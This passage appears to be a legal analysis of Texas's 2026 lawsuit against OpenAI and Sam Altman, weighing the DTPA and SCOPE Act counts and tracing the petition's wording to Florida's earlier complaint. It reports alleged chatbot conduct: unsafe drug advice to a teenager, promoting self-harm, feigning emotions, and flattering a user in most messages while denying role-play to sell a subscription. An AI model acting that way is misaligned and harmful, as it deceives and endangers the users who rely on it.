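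In its Kansas settlement, Roblox agreed to "implement or continue" parental controls, age verification, and limits on chat and on transfers of its virtual currency, according to KSL's *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M*. Some of these measures may predate the settlement, so the terms alone don't show whether it changed anything. Texas could ask Roblox to list its existing measures separately from the new ones.

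No Texas settlement with Snap is known either. Shortly before Texas sued Snap, the company settled separate claims in California over addictive design rather than go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government. Discord's temporary injunction is not a final settlement. The suits against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still pending in May 2026.

No jury is known to have decided any of the Texas attorney general's technology cases under these laws. The settlements resolved none of the disputed legal questions, and Meta's 2026 judgment bars anyone from using it as an admission or a precedent in another case. The clearest example is the first suit under CUBI, which settled for $1.4 billion without a court ruling on whether Tag Suggestions violated the law or how to count the violations.

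Unlike the other companies, TikTok was found liable. A judge rather than a jury ruled that it had violated the DTPA. It has often settled elsewhere. Stan reports that it paid the US Justice Department $400 million over children's privacy and had never faced a jury in the lawsuits over teenage addiction.

As of early December 2026, there was no known settlement between Texas and TikTok and no known ruling on penalties. If the case goes to judgment, the court will have to decide what counts as a violation under the DTPA. Liu found two deceptive practices. If each practice is one violation, TikTok would owe at most $20,000 in penalties for the two practices. If each practice is a separate violation for every affected Texas user, the maximum is $20 billion per million users.

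## What the OpenAI petition claims, must prove and asks for

The claims against OpenAI remain allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on any of them. Texas's 67-page petition, filed on October 23, 2026, names six OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026). The first TikTok petition, based on the SCOPE Act alone, was 14 pages, according to Kelley Drye's *Texas AG Sues TikTok in First Lawsuit Brought Under SCOPE Act*. The OpenAI petition has two counts. The DTPA count combines five complaints about how OpenAI describes and offers ChatGPT, and the SCOPE Act count concerns minors' accounts and their parents' control over them.

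Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) quotes both counts at length. Hetzscholdt's *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims* (2026) presents a detailed analysis of the petition by ChatGPT-6. The analysis deserves some caution because ChatGPT-6 is the defendant's own product, but it criticizes both sides and gives page numbers that anyone can check.

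According to that analysis, Texas expressly disclaimed any claim under federal law. This should help keep the case in Collin County. A defendant can usually move a case to federal court if the case raises a federal question or the parties are citizens of different states. A state does not count as a citizen for this purpose, so without a federal claim OpenAI has few ways to move the case.

### The five complaints under the DTPA

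The broadest complaint is that OpenAI failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers. Under subdivision 24 of the DTPA's list, Texas must prove that OpenAI knew of a danger and withheld that information to induce a purchase, which fits paying subscribers best. For users of the free version, Texas can rely on the general ban on deceptive practices, as it can against TikTok.

Texas opened the petition with a 2015 remark it attributes to Altman, that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The remark may not help the failure-to-warn claim. Altman made it publicly, years before ChatGPT existed, so OpenAI can cite it as evidence that its chief executive never hid his worries. Texas can answer that the remark did not warn parents that a chatbot might give a teenager bad advice about drugs.

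In the petition, for example, Texas alleged that Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT advised him that it was safe to combine Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, citing a lawsuit by his parents. If the conversation went as alleged, it shows a specific danger and ties the product to an injury in Texas, which should also help the state with jurisdiction. Texas would still need test results, user reports or internal messages to show that OpenAI knew beforehand that ChatGPT gave such advice, but according to Hetzscholdt, the petition relies extensively on allegations from other lawsuits.

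Texas also alleges that OpenAI offers content unsuitable for children without adequate age verification. The DTPA does not require companies to verify ages, so the state must identify a statement that was misleading because adequate checks were lacking. An advertisement reproduced on page 16 of the petition seems to provide one, since it describes protections for teenagers as built into the product. A parent could reasonably take this to mean the protections apply to any teenager who uses ChatGPT. If a 14-year-old can avoid them by entering a false birth date, Texas has an argument much like the one that succeeded against TikTok's Restricted Mode.

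Texas could easily test this claim as its investigator did on Snapchat, by opening accounts with different birth dates, asking the same questions on each, and recording the answers. Other people's findings would be less useful unless Texas could show how they reached them. Bot Mutiny reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for teens shortly before the suit. The rating is an opinion about risk, and a court would want to see the conversations it was based on.

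The third complaint is that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". The examples include invented legal authorities, unreliable medical advice and incorrect financial guidance. The attorney general's office wrote in its press release that "professionals have suffered public humiliation", probably referring to lawyers who had cited invented cases in court filings.

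These examples show that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but OpenAI has long said so in a notice in the product. Texas therefore has to find a statement that promised more accuracy than ChatGPT delivered. Pieces Technologies had made this easy by advertising an error rate. The published accounts of the OpenAI petition mention no such figure, but describe a more general argument that OpenAI encourages people to rely on ChatGPT for medical, financial and professional decisions without telling them enough about its limits.

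That argument could still succeed if an advertisement shows someone acting on ChatGPT's advice, because a jury might give the picture more weight than a line of small print. To prove the advertisement misleading, Texas would have to measure how often the version available when it ran got that kind of task wrong, since errors by a 2023 model are weak evidence about a 2026 advertisement.

### Deaths, shootings and the claim of safety

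The most serious facts in the petition support the fourth complaint, that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". Texas describes the deaths of Nelson, Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin, among other cases. The petition's second page reproduces OpenAI's claim that it built ChatGPT with safety in mind.

This assertion is harder to challenge than the advertisement about teenagers because it describes how OpenAI made the product rather than how the product behaves. It is also about as vague as Meta's claim that its glasses are "designed for privacy". OpenAI can respond with evidence of its safety work, and the deaths do not directly contradict the assertion, since a company can take care over safety and still fail. Texas's allegation that OpenAI tested its products too little is more relevant. Evidence that OpenAI cut testing short to meet a launch date, or overruled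 employees who objected, would contradict a claim about how it built ChatGPT.

Texas also cited two mass shootings outside the state. It alleged that a Florida State University student had asked ChatGPT questions before a 2025 shooting that killed two people and wounded six, and that a shooter who killed nine people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had talked extensively with the chatbot beforehand. The victims were not Texas consumers, and there is no sign that they had read OpenAI's advertising. The shootings can still help show that a safety claim made to Texans was false and how serious the violation was, which is a factor in setting a DTPA penalty. OpenAI will probably ask the judge to keep evidence of the shootings from the jury on the ground that it is more prejudicial than informative.

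The petition also makes the larger accusation that OpenAI's rise is "attributable to a web of deceit and the exploitation of users". Hetzscholdt's analysis objects that Texas repeatedly moves from evidence that ChatGPT can behave dangerously to asserting that OpenAI engineered the danger for profit. The objection is fair, but Texas can win without proving the larger accusation, because most of its DTPA claims require a misleading act, not a plan to harm anyone. Proof of such a plan would mainly affect the size of the penalty.

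### A chatbot that claims to have feelings

The fifth complaint goes further than the earlier Texas suits because the allegedly false statements come from the product itself. Texas alleged that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to gain users' trust and keep them engaged. OpenAI is unlikely to argue in its defense that ChatGPT has feelings. The allegation fits well under subdivision 5 of the DTPA's list, which covers claims that a product has characteristics it does not have.

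Texas had come close to this theory in 2025, when it investigated Character.AI over chatbots that claimed to be licensed therapists. Character.AI could point out that a user had created the character. ChatGPT's ordinary persona has no outside author, and OpenAI trained the model that writes the replies. This makes the replies easier to attribute to OpenAI and should also weaken a defense under Section 230.

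Texas would still have to produce actual conversations and show how an ordinary user would understand them. Few people would take the polite phrase "I'm sorry to hear that" as a report of sorrow, but a message telling a lonely 15-year-old that ChatGPT loves her is much closer to a false statement of fact. OpenAI would have a good defense if the user had asked ChatGPT to play a character in a story. A few transcripts might prove individual violations, but Texas would need to know how common such replies are before it could claim penalties for many users.

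### Altman as a defendant

In *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, Smalley (2026) called the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual. Texas quoted Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in its WhatsApp petition, for instance, but did not name him as a defendant.

The DTPA applies to individuals as well as companies. In *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court held that a home builder's sales agent was personally liable under the act for his own misrepresentations to buyers. Texas therefore has a legal basis for suing Altman, but it should have to identify misleading statements he made or helped make, because his position at the company would not be enough. The 2015 remark is of little use here because it was a warning rather than an assurance.

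Altman could also dispute the court's jurisdiction over him separately from OpenAI. Selling subscriptions in Texas gives OpenAI a business connection with the state that its chief executive does not automatically share. Texas would have to show that Altman's own statements or decisions were sufficiently connected to the state, and the Google and Yelp rulings disagree about statements made from outside it.

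### Whether the SCOPE Act covers ChatGPT

Texas can win its second count only if ChatGPT is a service that the SCOPE Act regulates. The act's main test requires three social features: interaction between users, public or semi-public profiles, and content that other users can view. Someone who only asks ChatGPT for help with algebra does not interact with another user, and no other user can see the conversation.

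The news accounts of the petition do not mention any allegation that ChatGPT connects its users to each other. The closest they come is a Common Sense Media finding, cited in the petition, that one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. This may explain why Texas thinks the act should apply, but it does not meet the statute's requirement of interaction with "other users", because a chatbot is not a user.

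Texas could make a better argument from group chats, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2025. Several people can join one conversation with the chatbot, and participants set up a short profile with a name and photo. The state could use these features to argue that ChatGPT meets each part of the test. OpenAI could reply that only invited people can join a group, so the profiles are not even partly public, and that a minor feature should not turn a product people mostly use alone into a social network.

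The act's exemption for providers that mainly offer content they generate or select themselves also favors OpenAI. But to rely on it, OpenAI would have to say that it generates ChatGPT's replies, which would make it harder to argue under Section 230 that someone else supplied them. OpenAI would be safer arguing only that its users do not interact with one another.

The attorney general's office has treated AI products as covered by the act since its 2024 inquiry into Character.AI. The law firm Hunton said at the time that the act placed guardrails on "digital service providers, including AI companies". That is true of an AI company whose service meets the act's test, as Character.AI's may, but it does not settle whether ChatGPT meets it.

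A more recent statement by Texas could help OpenAI. After the Fifth Circuit ruled in July 2026 that Section 230 barred the act's filtering duty, Texas asked it to reconsider. According to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026), the state argued that the law "regulates social-media companies' own speech and expressive products". The state was arguing about Section 230, not about which services the act covers, but OpenAI can quote the statement to argue that the Legislature was regulating social media.

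Section 509.057 separately requires age verification by providers with a large share of material that is harmful to minors or obscene, and this duty does not depend on the main test. According to Hetzscholdt's analysis, the section is not the principal basis of the SCOPE count. That is understandable, because Texas would have great difficulty showing that a third of what ChatGPT writes is harmful to minors or obscene.

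On the published evidence, the SCOPE count is the part of the case most likely to fail early. Texas can amend its petition to add facts about group chats or other shared features. If the SCOPE count fails, the DTPA count can still continue.

### OpenAI's age checks and parental controls

Even if the SCOPE Act covers ChatGPT, some of what Texas alleged would not violate it. The state said that the free version "has no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", nearly the same words that ABC17 News had quoted from Florida's suit in June. It said that the paid version "nominally asks users to provide their age" but does not check the answer. But the act requires most services only to have users register an age, so asking without checking can be enough.

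Texas has a stronger claim against the free version if people can open a free account without giving an age. If Texas means people who use ChatGPT without an account, OpenAI can answer that the duty to register an age arises only when a provider opens an account.

OpenAI describes its product differently. In a statement that ABC17 News quoted in its report on the Florida suit, the company said it had built a more protective experience for minors and a tool that predicts whether a user is under 18. It said that users whose age is uncertain get the protective version by default, and that parents have tools to monitor their children's use. In October, responding to eight other states that had just sued it, OpenAI again cited parental controls and protections for different age groups, but acknowledged that no safety system is perfect.

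If age prediction was working on free accounts in October, "no gatekeeping" was an overstatement. The rest of the allegation could still be accurate, because predicting an age is not the same as verifying it. How well the tool works matters more than whether it exists. It can fail by treating a child as an adult, and Texas can ask in discovery for OpenAI's error rates, which would show how often that happens.

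The age-prediction tool could also create a legal risk for OpenAI. Most of the SCOPE Act's duties apply only to a minor whom the provider "knows to be a minor". Without the tool, OpenAI could say that it did not know the age of a child who had entered a false birth date. Once the tool has classified the child as under 18, Texas can argue that OpenAI knows the child is a minor. OpenAI would reply that an estimate is not knowledge, and that its protective version also includes adults whose age it could not determine. That reply is weaker if the tool marked the account as a minor's with high confidence.

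Teenagers whose parents use the controls are the clearest case, because a parent's use of the act's powers makes the child a known minor. These families have also made the most effort to supervise, so the count may most strongly protect children who already have some protection.

Texas alleged that OpenAI does not request or verify information about a supposed parent's identity or relationship to the child. It made almost the same claim against Snap, and if the claim is accurate, OpenAI has little defense except that the act does not apply. Texas also alleged that the existing controls do not let parents properly supervise their teenagers' use and privacy settings, or limit the sharing and sale of a child's information. The state therefore accepts that some controls exist but disputes whether they are good enough. A court could settle much of this dispute by comparing the options on the settings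 screen with the tools listed in the statute.

To prove a claim over unauthorized data sharing, Texas would also have to show that OpenAI shared or sold a known minor's information. Training a model in-house on a child's conversations does not clearly count as sharing or selling, but it might violate the act's separate rule that a provider may use a known minor's data only for the purpose for which it collected the data.

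### The orders Texas wants

The requests in the OpenAI petition go well beyond those in the Snap and Discord cases. The table compares each main request with the two laws.

| Request | Basis in the DTPA | Basis in the SCOPE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ChatGPT from minors in Texas | Weak; OpenAI could correct its statements instead | Weak; the act lets minors use covered services, with limits |
| Verify users' ages | Depends on what OpenAI promised about age checks | Most services need only register ages |
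| No new model for Texans without an evaluator's approval | Weak | None |
| No tips on suicide, eating disorders or violence | Better if OpenAI told users that ChatGPT refuses such requests | Federal courts have blocked the nearest provision |
| Restrict features that encourage compulsive use | Weak; a warning could end the deception | Parents' tools to limit time only |
| Civil penalties | Up to $10,000 per violation | The same, through the DTPA |
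| Disgorgement | Money or property taken from people | The same, through the DTPA |

The ban on minors is hard to justify under the SCOPE Act, in which the Legislature let children use a social service if it follows certain rules and gives parents control. Under the order Texas wants, a parent who had read every warning and approved of ChatGPT could not let a 17-year-old use it for schoolwork. Texas sought less strict terms from Snap, namely honest age ratings, verified parents and limits on data. To obey the order, OpenAI would also have to check the age of every Texas user, which raises the free-speech objections to general age checks.

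The proposed order on new models is more novel. Texas wants the court to bar OpenAI from releasing any new AI model to users in the state until "an independent third-party evaluator, approved by the Court," has reviewed the model's safety guardrails and approved its release. The DTPA and the SCOPE Act don't require companies to get approval before releasing a product, and neither does TRAIGA, the law that the Legislature wrote for AI. Months before this suit, Crowell & Moring described Paxton's technology cases as "an aggressive campaign of regulation through enforcement", and this request fits that description better than anything in the earlier petitions.

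A judge would also need to know what the evaluator is supposed to measure. The quoted request contains no standard for a safe model and leaves unclear whether an update to an existing model counts as a new one. The evaluator would in effect write those rules, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it misunderstood them.

Texas could defend a narrower order more easily. If a court finds that OpenAI made false safety claims, it could require independent testing before the company makes a similar claim about a new model. OpenAI could still release the model without the claim. The company might instead agree to outside evaluation in a settlement, as Meta agreed to independent audits in August, since a settlement can include terms that a judge would hesitate to impose.

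Texas also wants the court to stop ChatGPT from giving users tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence, according to Smalley. The request resembles the SCOPE Act's filtering duty, which the federal courts blocked under Section 230. The Section 230 objection is weaker here because OpenAI's model writes the tips, and the company could comply by changing its own product without reviewing anyone else's posts. The order would need careful wording, because one that covered all discussion of suicide could prevent ChatGPT from telling someone how to get help.

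The requests for money have a clearer legal basis. Texas sought monetary relief of over $1,000,000, the highest of the standard brackets that Texas procedure requires plaintiffs to choose from, so the figure is not an estimate of what the case is worth. At $10,000 each, 101 violations would exceed $1,000,000. Texas also asked for attorneys' fees and a jury trial.

Disgorgement means giving up money gained through illegal conduct. Bot Mutiny describes a request for disgorgement of the defendants' assets, which sounds broader than the DTPA allows. The act's restitution provision covers money and property taken from people, most obviously subscription fees that Texans paid because of a misleading statement. Texas emphasized that OpenAI's value had risen from about $17 billion to more than $1.4 trillion in four years, but that increase mostly reflects what investors would pay for a share of the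 company, and the state would struggle to describe it as money taken from Texas consumers.

### Why Texas may have left out TRAIGA and the TDPSA

The petition's most surprising omission is TRAIGA, the state's general AI law, which specifically forbids AI that encourages self-harm and carries penalties up to 20 times those of the DTPA. The attorney general's office is not known to have explained the choice, but the statute suggests several reasons.

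Intent is probably the main obstacle to the state's TRAIGA claim. The law requires proof that OpenAI intended to encourage self-harm, and neither the deaths described in the petition nor proof that OpenAI knew of the danger would establish that. Under the DTPA, the state can use the same facts to argue that a claim of safety was false.

Some of the main events in the petition, including Nelson's death and the Florida shooting, happened in 2025, before TRAIGA took effect. Texas could still have brought a TRAIGA claim over later conduct, but it would have had to leave out some of its most powerful examples or use them only as background.

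A TRAIGA claim would also have delayed the suit because the law has a 60-day cure period. To bring one on October 23, the office would have had to send notice by August 24. Paxton was then running for the US Senate, and the election was on November 3. The timing may have influenced the choice of claims, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The absence of a TDPSA claim is a little easier to understand. OpenAI could perhaps have cured a violation of that law by changing a consent screen or a privacy notice, and the law's special rule for children does not cover teenagers, the subject of much of the petition. Still, the petition accuses OpenAI of collecting minors' data without parental oversight, and the Texas Attorney General's Office had invoked the TDPSA together with the SCOPE Act when it began investigating Character.AI in 2024.

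Texas may still add claims under either law. It may already have sent OpenAI a private notice under one or both, and it could amend the petition after the cure period ends, much as it threatened to do with the television makers.

### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI did not immediately answer Klibanoff's request for comment on the day of the filing. A spokesperson later told Smalley that the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT, reduce risks and build more safeguards. The spokesperson also said OpenAI wanted to work with Texas and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company".

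The press statement did not address any particular allegation, but its last part suggests how OpenAI may oppose the order on new models. If only OpenAI needed an evaluator's approval, Texans could switch to a competitor whose models nobody had reviewed, and the order might do little for their safety. Klibanoff noted that one of OpenAI's main competitors is Elon Musk, who was helping to fund Paxton's Senate campaign. OpenAI may raise that connection to suggest that Texas singled it out, but a prosecutor's motive is rarely a defense to an otherwise sound civil claim.

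As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Altman is known to have filed an answer or tried to move the case to federal court, and no ruling is known. In Texas, a defendant's answer is due on the first Monday after 20 days have passed since the petition was served, so the company may already have filed one. To dispute the court's jurisdiction, OpenAI or Altman would have to file a special appearance before or with that answer. Either side could then appeal the ruling on it, and in Google's case that appeal took almost two years.

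Paxton's successor, Nathan Johnson, will therefore handle most of the case, and he could continue, narrow, settle or drop it. A simple way to narrow it would be to withdraw the SCOPE count and the request for approval of new models, and focus on what OpenAI told parents about its protections for teenagers.

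## Where the OpenAI claims came from

Almost five months before Texas sued OpenAI, Florida filed a complaint against the company that shares many sentences with the Texas petition. Ashley Keller of Keller Postman, who represents Texas, was also one of Florida's lawyers. Florida's complaint is the most likely source of the petition's DTPA claims, but the SCOPE Act count comes from Texas's own earlier cases. Paxton's Senate campaign may help explain the timing of the suit, but it explains little of the legal theory.

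### What Texas had already done

Paxton's office had used most of the petition's ideas before, so it could have written a similar one without Florida's help. The closest precedent is Texas's suit against Snap, which it also filed in Collin County. Bloomberg Government reported that the Snap suit combined claims under the same two laws. The SCOPE Act count against OpenAI closely follows the counts against Snap. Florida could not have supplied this count, because the SCOPE Act is a Texas law.

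The Texas Attorney General's office had also made a claim similar to the one that ChatGPT pretends to have feelings. When it began investigating Character.AI and Meta AI Studio in August 2025, it accused AI platforms of "posing as sources of emotional support" while giving users generic replies "engineered to align with harvested personal data". The law firm Hudson Cook noted both concerns in its summary of the inquiry. Texas had connected false sympathy with data collection more than nine months before Florida accused OpenAI of something similar.

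Texas also didn't need a new legal theory, because under the reading of the DTPA that Bracewell and Syed describe, it could compare OpenAI's advertisements and safety pages with what the company does.

| Element of the OpenAI petition | Earlier Texas matter | In Florida's complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| DTPA and SCOPE Act together | Snap | No; Florida used its own consumer law and the federal children's privacy law |
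| No check on a parent's identity | TikTok (2024), Snap | No; Florida objected that OpenAI did not get parents' consent |
| Failure to warn | Snap, Discord | Yes |
| False claims of safety | TikTok (2025), Roblox, Snap | Yes |
| False claims of reliability | Pieces Technologies | Yes |
| False human traits | Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, in part | Yes |
| Features that encourage compulsive use | Snap, Netflix | Yes |
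| Chief executive as a defendant | None known | Yes |
| Deaths and shootings linked to a chatbot | None known | Yes |
| Ban on use by minors | None known | No |
| Approval of new models | None known | No |

Two of the Texas precedents match the OpenAI claims less closely than the table suggests. Pieces had advertised a specific error rate, while Texas's petition against OpenAI challenges a more general impression of reliability, using the same kinds of examples that Florida had used in June. The 2025 inquiry mainly concerned chatbots that claimed to hold professional licenses or promised privacy, not ones that claimed to care about the user.

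The earlier cases also don't explain why the office named Altman or gave so much space to deaths and shootings. Florida had done both in June. Victims' families had also sued OpenAI over several of the deaths, and Bot Mutiny reports that British Columbia has sued the company and Altman over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

### The wording of Florida's complaint

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The table compares phrases from the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) with phrases that Bot Mutiny quotes from the Texas petition and that Klibanoff quotes from the Texas press release.

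| Subject | Florida, June 2026 | Texas, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rise | "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users" | Identical (petition) |
| OpenAI's value | From about $17 billion to over $850 billion | From about $17 billion to over $1.4 trillion (petition) |
| Free version | "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever" | Identical (petition) |
| Reliability | "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability" | Identical (petition) |
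| Self-harm | "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety" | Identical (petition) |
| Shootings | "aided and abetted in deadly rampages" | Identical (press release) |
| Sympathy | "a tool that feigns human compassion" | "a tool that fakes human compassion" (press release) |

The longest known match is the passage in the press release that calls these events a "litany of harms". Florida's version has 74 words. Texas changed "feigns" to "fakes", "Defendants'" to "the company's" and "danger" to "dangers", and kept the other 71 words in the same order. Two offices working independently would not write such similar passages.

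Florida opened with material from OpenAI's page on parental controls, which it answered with "Not so." Texas changed the order, opening with Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, which Florida had left until paragraph 157.

Both states also describe the deaths of Sam Nelson, Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin and the shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge. Nelson was a Texan, but Florida cited his death in court more than four months before Texas did.

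### From unfairness to deception

All five complaints in the Texas DTPA count also appear among the ten practices listed in Florida's first count. That count alleges unfair practices, which Florida's consumer law forbids along with unconscionable and deceptive ones. In Florida, a practice can be unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral or substantially injures consumers, even if the company never lied about it. The DTPA provision Texas is enforcing, however, covers only false, misleading or deceptive acts.

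Four of the five complaints carry over to the DTPA fairly well. Three already allege a false representation about safety, reliability or human traits, and Florida repeated the fourth, the failure to warn, in a separate count for deception. Florida wrote the fifth, that OpenAI offers unsuitable content without adequate age checks, purely as an unfairness complaint. That helps explain why it fits the DTPA badly unless Texas can connect it to something OpenAI promised.

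Florida's deception count has its own list, parts of which would suit the DTPA better. For example, Florida accused OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. Texas could amend its petition to turn its allegation of poor testing into a similar deception claim by identifying what OpenAI told the public about its tests.

### Florida's evidence

The shared text may also explain how Texas could sue OpenAI without a known investigation. Florida's footnotes cite press reports, academic studies, other people's lawsuits and OpenAI's own pages and advertisements. Anyone could collect this material without a civil investigative demand.

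Some of Florida's allegations would be useful in a deception case. According to Florida, Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on controlling advanced AI, but the team received only 1% to 2%. Florida also alleged that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to the day before a Google release, and replaced months of safety tests with a one-week evaluation. It said Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

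Texas used this kind of discrepancy between promise and practice against Google and TikTok. But Florida took the computing figures from a New Yorker article, and Texas would need documents or witnesses to prove them to a jury. Texas would also have to show that the public had heard the promise and would have understood it as a claim about ChatGPT's safety.

Florida's evidence on reliability is weaker. Florida cited an international study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about world events. The study covered more than one company's product, so the figure is not ChatGPT's error rate. It also tested answers about the news, while the advertisements Florida described show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. Florida also pointed out, more convincingly, that these advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

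Florida had a more useful example for a claim about false human traits. It alleged that ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school, that he was close to a major mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it told him it was not. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of their communications.

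If Texas found a similar case among its own residents, it could connect a false statement in a chat to a purchase. That would weaken the argument that the DTPA does not cover free services, at least for that user. It would also be better evidence than a chatbot's first-person pronouns, which Florida treated as deceptive in themselves but many people understand as a convention.

Florida also showed Texas how to plead a case against Altman. It alleged that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, and it quoted his description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". That quote supports a deception claim much better than the 2015 remark does, because Altman was promoting a product that people could use. Florida still brought its fraud count against OpenAI alone, though it named Altman in the other nine counts.

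### Keller Postman's role

The signature pages of Florida's complaint list Keller and two colleagues from Keller Postman, Jessica Beringer and Alex Dravillas, below the attorney general's lawyers. The simplest explanation for the shared text is that Keller's firm helped write the Florida complaint and reused the text in Texas.

That explanation is likely but not certain, because Florida's complaint was public and Paxton's staff could have copied it themselves. Keller Postman had represented Texas against technology companies since 2020, so its lawyers may also have applied what they learned in that work to the Florida case.

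Lawyers often reuse their own pleadings, which is not improper. If the firm is working for a share of the recovery, as it did in the Texas face-recognition case against Meta, using the same research for two states also makes each suit cheaper to bring. But Texas risks bringing a claim that was written for a broader law and may not fit its own. OpenAI's lawyers can also compare the two pleadings, ask why Texas left out certain facts or claims, and use any answer that helps them in the other state.

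### Texas's two counts and Florida's ten

Four of Florida's ten counts are under its consumer protection law. They allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and unfair practices based on violations of the federal children's privacy law. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, which Florida defined as an annoyance to the community or harm to public health. These six are mostly common-law claims, which come from court decisions rather than a consumer statute.

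| | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices | Deceptive practices |
| Children's law | Federal privacy law, through the state's consumer law | SCOPE Act |
| Other claims | Negligence, product defects, fraud, nuisance | None |
| Orders on children | Notice and a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13 | No access for minors |
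| Orders on new models | None | Approval by an outside evaluator |
| Civil penalties | Up to $10,000 per willful violation | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Other money | Damages, including triple and punitive damages; restitution; disgorgement | Disgorgement |

Texas replaced the federal privacy claim with the SCOPE count. The federal law covers children under 13, while the SCOPE Act covers known minors up to age 17. The Texas count therefore fits the teenagers in the petition better, if the act applies to ChatGPT.

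The office is not known to have explained why it left out the other claims. One likely reason is that to win on negligence or defective design, Florida has to prove that ChatGPT caused deaths or other injuries, and OpenAI can argue that each person had other troubles. Florida's fraud count also alleges that consumers relied on what OpenAI told them. Texas maintains that it need not prove injury or reliance under the DTPA. Against negligence or product claims in Texas, OpenAI could also have cited *In re Facebook*, in which the Texas Supreme Court dismissed such claims against a platform, although the harmful messages in that case came from other users.

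Texas's requests for court orders are harder to explain. Texas brought only two counts, but it asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to block new models until an evaluator approves them. Florida's ten-count suit asked for fairly modest changes. OpenAI would have to stop the practices at issue, warn people of the risks, and get a parent's consent before collecting data from young children.

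Texas did not bring a nuisance claim, which would have been the best basis for the most ambitious orders it requested. In a nuisance case, a court can require a company to remove the conditions that harm the public. A New Mexico judge relied on a nuisance finding to order five years of supervised changes at Meta.

### The other states that sued first

Texas began investigating chatbots early but was slow to sue over them. The Texas Attorney General's Office announced its first inquiry into Character.AI in December 2024. Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot when it sued Character.AI in January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI that June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* called the case the first such suit against the company.

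On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own state courts, but the shared date suggests that they coordinated. Texas filed nine days later, making it at least the tenth state to sue the company.

The eight suits are a less likely source for the Texas petition than Florida's complaint. Bot Mutiny says they allege that ChatGPT coached children to harm themselves, which overlaps with only part of Texas's allegations. The suits are more relevant to the petition's timing, because they made October a natural month for another state to act. On the day those states sued, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

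### Paxton's Senate campaign and Elon Musk

Paxton sued OpenAI 11 days before the election in which he was seeking a US Senate seat. Hallas (2026) linked the suit to his campaign in the headline *Paxton sues OpenAI as Senate campaign nears end*. The Florida complaint makes the political explanation for the date more plausible, because the examples and arguments that the two states share had been available to Texas since June 1.

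Elon Musk's money is another possible motive. He owns a competing AI business, which makes the chatbot Grok. In September 2026 he gave $158 million to the main super PAC supporting Senate Republicans, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk donates over $150 million to Senate GOP group*. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on an election but cannot give money to a candidate, so the donation did not go to Paxton's own campaign. It still helped him a great deal. Birenbaum and Serrano (2026) reported in *Elon Musk is the donor behind Senate Republicans' massive rescue mission* that it transformed the Texas race.

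There is no public evidence that Musk asked for the suit or influenced its terms, but a critic could also point to the orders that Texas wants. The ban on minors and the approval of new models have no known source in Florida's complaint or earlier Texas cases, and they would restrict OpenAI without restricting Grok. They also attracted attention during the campaign. The headline of WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026) went on to mention the proposed ban for Texas children. However, states commonly ask for more than they expect a court to grant, so that they have something to concede in a settlement.

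Critics say Texas sued OpenAI, Musk's competitor, but left Musk alone. Klibanoff reported that Musk's chatbot, Grok, had been criticized for letting users make pornographic deepfakes from photos, including photos of children. California's attorney general had opened an investigation, but Texas had not acted against Musk. TRAIGA has covered sexual deepfakes since January 2026, so Texas could have investigated under it, although the required intent would be difficult to prove.

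An outsider cannot fully confirm that Texas did nothing, because the office doesn't have to announce its demands and can resolve a complaint privately during TRAIGA's cure period. The comparison is also less damning because Texas is not known to have sued any other company over a chatbot, including Character.AI, which it investigated twice. A fairer test would be whether the office received similar complaints about Grok and ChatGPT and treated them differently.

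The office is not known to have replied to the criticism about Musk or Grok. In its press release, it said it sued because of the harm ChatGPT had done, and it accused OpenAI of pursuing large fortunes while knowing the dangers.

The date also has ordinary explanations. The DTPA generally requires seven days' notice before a suit, so Texas would have had to contact OpenAI by October 16, two days after the eight other states sued. The timing is as consistent with Texas following those states as with it choosing to file before the election. Paxton had also sued technology companies at other points in his campaign. Crowell & Moring describes suits against Netflix, Meta and Discord within days of each other in May.

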